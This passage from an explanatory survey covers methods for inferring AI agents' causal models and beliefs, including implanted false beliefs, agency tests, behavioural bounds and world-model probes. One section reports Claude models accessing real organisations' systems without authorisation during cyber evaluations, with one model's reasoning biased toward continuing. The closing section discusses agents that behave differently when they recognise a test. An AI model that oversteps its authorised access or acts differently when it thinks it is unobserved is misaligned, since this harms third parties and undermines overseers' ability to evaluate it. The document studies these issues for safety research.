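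*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to make false beliefs easier to switch on and off. It trained a model on 200 to 500 documents for each fact, with the fact stated in the system prompt, to teach it to believe whatever facts appeared there. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the beliefs did not survive repeated objections in conversation and were weaker than those of models trained in the ordinary way on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

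These results are compatible with the theorems. A false fact with few connections to other facts rarely leads to a mistake, whereas one that contradicts basic knowledge conflicts with much of what the model uses in other tasks. But the results don't test how long implanted beliefs would last under training that penalised acting on them. For example, a model that believed a stop button was disconnected might lose that belief the first time it observed the button working.

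### Mistaking real systems for an exercise

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concluded that the models had mostly mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise. Only the most recent of the three models stopped when it realised that its target was real. This is consistent with the idea that more advanced models respond better, but the report cautioned that three incidents were too few to be sure.

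By September, Anthropic no longer fully accepted its own explanation. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they said. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated despite considerable evidence that they were real. When researchers re-ran it from points in the incident with clearer evidence, it acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If its actions had depended on the belief that nothing was real, weakening that belief should have changed them more.

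The error does not seem to be due to a lack of ability. Separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the task, and were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning during the incident was biased towards conclusions that let it continue.

The other two models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised its actions, so its behaviour depended partly on a false belief. The most recent model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a replica. It stopped once it discovered the mistake, but it carried on in most of the re-runs, so it may have stopped only by chance.

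Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident to test newer models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. They were right in this test, so the lower rate doesn't measure how often they would mistake a real system for a simulated one.

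## How to find out which causal model an agent uses

Anthropic had to back away from its first account of the Mythos 5 incident because it had treated the model's statements as evidence of what the model believed. Observing an agent's behavior avoids that problem, but agents with different causal models can behave identically throughout training.

Suppose a warehouse robot has to leave through one of two doors. One door is locked, and a green lamp shines over the other. A sensor in the lock controls the lamp, so the state of the lock determines whether the lamp is lit. One robot's implicit model has this causal direction right, and another robot's model reverses it, as if lighting the lamp released the lock. Both robots go to the lit door and always get out, so no record of their training, however long, can show which model each robot uses.

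A technician can distinguish the robots by lighting the lamp over the far door herself, regardless of which door is unlocked, and telling them she has done so. Suppose getting out is worth 1, walking to the far door subtracts 0.1, and each door is equally likely to be the open one. The robot with the correct model expects 0.5 from the near door and 0.4 from the far one, so it goes to the near door. The robot with the reversed arrow expects 0.9 from the far door, so it goes there.

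The technician has to tell the robots about the intervention. Otherwise, both would take the lamp as a sign of an open door and walk to the far end. Retraining them with the new lamps would not work either, because the mistaken robot could correct its model before anyone observed the mistake.

### Would the policy change if its effects changed?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

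Their main example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and choosing left with probability 0.30. If the mouse slipped the wrong way three quarters of the time, these figures would swap, and a mouse that knew this would go left.

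Kenton and colleagues give every variable a *mechanism*, a second variable that sets how the first depends on its direct causes. The mechanism of the mouse's position is the slipperiness of the ice, and the mechanism of its decision is its decision rule. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and checks whether the decision rule changes. To tell goals from means, she also cuts a variable off from its effects. If the mouse stopped adjusting to the ice once its position no longer affected the chance of cheese, that would show its position was only a means.

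Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct influence diagram, including which variables are decisions and which are utilities. They assume that the agent responds optimally to every change and that the experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes in any way she likes. This is feasible in a small simulation but very hard anywhere else. The result also depends on which variables she includes. For example, if she left out the cheese, the mouse's position would look like its goal.

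The method casts doubt on one of the remedies for manipulative recommenders, which was to reward the system for clicks predicted by a frozen model of the user. Suppose the developers built the user model from past clicks. Had people's opinions responded differently to posts, the click data would have been different, and so would the model's predictions and the policy that the recommender learned. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, that recommender adapts to how its posts influence people. The original influence diagram shows no path from the posts through the user's later opinions to the reward, and it does not show this adaptation. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical tests for incentives are reliable only when decision rules are the sole mechanisms that respond to other mechanisms.

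Their definition usually doesn't count a trained network with fixed weights as an agent, because the network will not adapt when its actions start to have different effects. The agent is the network together with the process that trained it. The test therefore shows which features of the environment shaped the policy, but is weaker evidence of what the finished network will do after a change. For example, training a CoinRun agent with the coin in random places would have produced a different policy, but the finished agent runs past a coin that someone has moved. A language model can adapt to a change described in its prompt, so an experimenter could run part of the test on it without retraining.

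### What past behaviour rules out

An observer may have to predict an agent's behaviour without experimenting on it. Bellot and colleagues suppose that she has seen the agent's inputs, its decisions and their results, including the agent's utility. She wants to know what the agent will do if an outside intervention fixes another variable. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility under its own model and has taken every possible decision at least occasionally. They also assume that the model is *grounded*, meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the training environment.

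Their worked case is the medical system that chooses between two treatments and then meets patients whose blood pressure a drug holds constant. In training, 40 per cent of patients have the blood pressure that the drug would produce, whichever treatment they get. For them the drug changes nothing, so a grounded model must be right about them. The first treatment works for all of these patients and the second for half. The model could imply anything about the other 60 per cent, because nobody has observed them at that blood pressure. With everyone on the drug, the system may therefore expect

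- the first treatment to work in 40 to 100 per cent of patients
- the second treatment to work in 20 to 80 per cent

The first treatment's advantage could be anything from −0.4 to 0.8, and the observer cannot say which one the system will choose.

When the outcome is simply success or failure and the agent observes nothing before deciding, the general condition is short. Let Z be the variable that will be fixed at z, and Y the outcome, with 1 for success. The observer can rule out treatment B if, for some other treatment A,

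P(Z = z, Y = 1 | do(A)) + P(Z = z, Y = 0 | do(B)) > 1

For the medical system, the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Whenever the condition fails for every alternative, B is at least as good as every other option under some grounded model. Better analysis of the same data would therefore not help, but data on more patients who already resemble the new ones would. If over two thirds of the training patients had had the relevant blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, the observer could have ruled out the second treatment.

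Bellot and colleagues also weaken their assumptions. A figure above zero in the following table would let the observer rule out the other treatment:

| What the observer assumes | Least possible advantage of the first treatment | Least possible advantage of the second |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded model, drug fixes blood pressure | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Model's probabilities slightly wrong (total variation distance up to 0.1) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
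| System pursues its own measure of health, which is good in at least 90% of cases where the official one is | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| No drug, but an older population in which 90% have that blood pressure | −0.55 | −1.00 |

The figures in the last row may be too pessimistic, because they come from a theorem that doesn't give the tightest possible bound. Grounding in several environments narrows the range. But if the agent learns that something about blood pressure has changed and not what, the observer can't rule anything out, whatever data she has.

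Some of an agent's beliefs can't be inferred from its behaviour, even in the training environment. On one common definition, a decision is fair to a person if the outcome would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that an agent's behaviour can never rule out that it believes its decisions are fair in this sense, and can never establish that it believes they are even close to fair. Beliefs about harm can be partly inferred. If one treatment works for 70 per cent of patients and another for 50 per cent, a grounded agent must expect that giving everyone the second would harm at least 20 per cent of patients, because the first would have worked for them and the second would not.

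### Choices that reveal a graph

An observer who controls the agent's data can learn much more. In *Subjective Causality in Choice*, Ellis and Thysen imagine a drug company that shows a doctor various sets of patient records and watches what she prescribes. The doctor fits her own causal graph to the records, as Spiegler's agents do.

In their example, she chooses between treatments A and B for Alzheimer's disease, which is associated with two changes in the brain, plaques and tangles. Almost no patients on A have plaques, and almost all patients on B do. Tangles occur in 25 per cent of patients on A and 75 per cent on B. The share of healthy patients is as follows:

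| | No tangles | Tangles |
|---|---|---|
| No plaques | 60% | 20% |
| Plaques | 70% | 30% |

A doctor who thinks that treatment affects tangles predicts

A: 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.50

B: 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.40

and prescribes A. Another doctor thinks that tangles influenced which treatment past patients received. She expects half of her patients to have tangles whatever she prescribes, so she predicts 0.40 for A and 0.50 for B, and prescribes B. Both graphs explain any set of records equally well, so the records can't settle which doctor is right, but the prescriptions show which graph each doctor uses.

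The main theorem covers agents with perfect graphs, in which any two direct causes of a variable are linked. An observer who sees such an agent's choices for every possible dataset can work out which outcome it cares about, which confounders it adjusts for, and the shortest causal chains from its action or a confounder to the outcome. Nothing else in the graph affects its choices. For example, one doctor may believe that treatment affects plaques and plaques affect health, and another may also believe that plaques do some of their damage by causing tangles. The two doctors will always prescribe the same treatment, because the measured effect of plaques on health already includes the damage done through tangles.

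To find the chains, the company can supply records in which plaques are unrelated to everything else. If the doctor is then indifferent between treatments, even when one is associated with better health, every chain in her graph must pass through plaques. Ellis and Thysen show that a finite number of carefully built datasets is enough. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) describes their further result, from 2025, that choices from a single dataset identify a perfect graph, up to graphs that are equivalent for prediction. This requires the observer to know the agent's utility function and the agent's choices to vary randomly in a specific way. The survey contrasts this approach with Halpern and Piermont's, which recovers the graph from preferences over interventions. Ellis and Thysen object that people usually control only a few of the variables that matter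 to them.

Researchers could try the same experiment on a language model by giving it invented patient records and asking for a prescription. The results would show how the model interprets tables in a prompt, which may have little to do with the causal model behind its other actions. The theorem also assumes that the agent never changes its graph in response to the data, but a capable model might well change it.

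### Accurate predictions without the law

These methods presuppose that the agent has a causal model, and a system can predict very well without the one its developers have in mind. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted planets' movements in unfamiliar solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. Kepler could also predict orbits. Newton explained them with a force that applies to many other problems:

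F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them.

To see whether the network had learned anything like this, Vafa and colleagues used an *inductive bias probe*. They trained the network a little further on a few examples of a new task whose answers depend only on the true state of the system, then looked at how it predicted the remaining answers. After training on 1 per cent of the forces in our solar system, it predicted the others poorly. They then trained it on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and searched for a short formula that described its output. Five samples produced five different formulas, none close to Newton's law. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), so distance had no effect. For a comparison model that received the true state, the search found the correct law every time.

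Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample, which may be too strong. A network with fixed weights computes a single function, and if that function is irregular enough, the best short formula for it will differ from one sample to the next. The comparison model also had an advantage because it received the masses directly, and a light planet's mass is hard to infer from its orbit because it barely affects that orbit. Even so, the network clearly did not generalise as Newton's law requires.

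Vafa and colleagues found a more specific shortcut in networks trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The networks nearly always proposed legal moves, but they tended to confuse positions that allow the same next moves. The researchers assigned random labels to board positions and tested whether the networks gave the same label to different games that had reached the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70, no better than one with no training on Othello (0.71). A recurrent network, an older type, improved from 0.23 to 0.63 with training. When the researchers trained one network to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but the legal moves right. Predicting a legal move requires knowing only which moves are legal, so training had not penalised the networks for confusing positions that share the same legal moves. Networks that did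 better on the labelling test also did better on new tasks, such as judging which player had more pieces.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the planetary network failed, which it says the earlier work left unclear. The design of the network seems to matter. Vafa and colleagues cite Lemos and colleagues, who recovered the law of gravity from a network with Newton's laws of motion built into it. Neither set of tests checks whether a network can predict what would happen if someone moved a planet or a piece, so a network could pass them and still be wrong about interventions.

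### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also search a network's internal activity for its model of the world. They usually use a probe, like those Slocum and colleagues used on implanted beliefs, which tries to read a particular fact from the activity, such as what is on one square of a game board. Vafa and colleagues point out that several descriptions of the world may be readable from the same activity, and a probe can't show which of them the network uses. For Othello, probes also gave different results depending on whether researchers described the pieces by colour or by whether they belonged to the player whose turn it was.

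A stronger test than a probe is to change the agent's internal activity and measure the effect on its decisions. Suppose researchers find the activity that tracks the lamps in the warehouse robot and set it to "left door lit" while the camera shows the right door lit. If the robot goes left, its decision depends on that activity, which a probe alone could not show.

This experiment would still not identify the robot's causal beliefs. A robot that thinks the lock controls the lamp and one that thinks the lamp controls the lock would both go left. The experiment would show what causes what inside the network, but not what the robot believes causes what in the warehouse. To distinguish the two robots, the researchers would have to inform each one that a technician controls the lamps, repeat the change to the network's activity, and check whether it still altered the robot's estimate of which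 door was open. An internal experiment therefore needs the same contrast between seeing and doing as a behavioural one, but it can reveal a belief that has not yet affected any decision.

### Inconsistent models, unknown goals and recognised tests

Some agents may have no single causal model to find. Ellis and Thysen give conditions that an agent's choices must satisfy if one graph is to explain them all. An observer can rule out a single graph if the choices violate any of these conditions. But a single graph can produce choices that look inconsistent. When an agent learns from the results of its own choices, adding a third option can make it choose one of the original two more often, because the new option changes the data from which the agent estimates the effects of its actions. Vafa and colleagues' probe can also show that a network lacks a particular model, provided someone has specified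 which model to look for. If there is no single model, neither method predicts what the agent will do next.

A strange goal can also produce the same behaviour as a mistaken belief. The robot that walks to the lit door after hearing that the lamp means nothing may believe that the lamp opens the lock, or it may have learned to seek out green lamps. To find out which, the technician could bolt both doors and tell the robot they are bolted. A robot that wants to get out would then have no reason to walk to either door, but one that wants to be near the lamp would still go to it. This is Kenton and colleagues' method of cutting a variable off from its effects, and it works when the experimenter can make the cut and the agent knows about it. Ellis and Thysen's method also identifies the goal if the agent cares about a single outcome. Bellot and colleagues can only allow for a hidden goal by widening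 their bounds, and if nothing links that goal to the measured utility, the bounds rule out nothing. Richens and Everitt's algorithm for recovering a causal model takes the utility function as given.

The behavioural methods do not yet work reliably on an agent that recognises a test, because they require it to treat each experiment as real. An agent that suspects a test may choose whatever it expects the tester to approve of, or take risks that it would avoid if it thought the consequences were real. For example, the harmful actions of Anthropic's newer models in the simulated Mythos 5 incident are evidence only of what those models do when they think nothing real is at stake.

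Bellot and colleagues' condition shows that such evidence can establish little by itself. Let Z record whether a situation looks real to the agent. If every recorded situation looked like a test, both probabilities in the condition are zero, and the observer cannot rule out any way the agent might act when it thinks the stakes are real. Without further assumptions, she could rule something out only if more than half of the recorded situations looked real to the agent and she knew which ones did.
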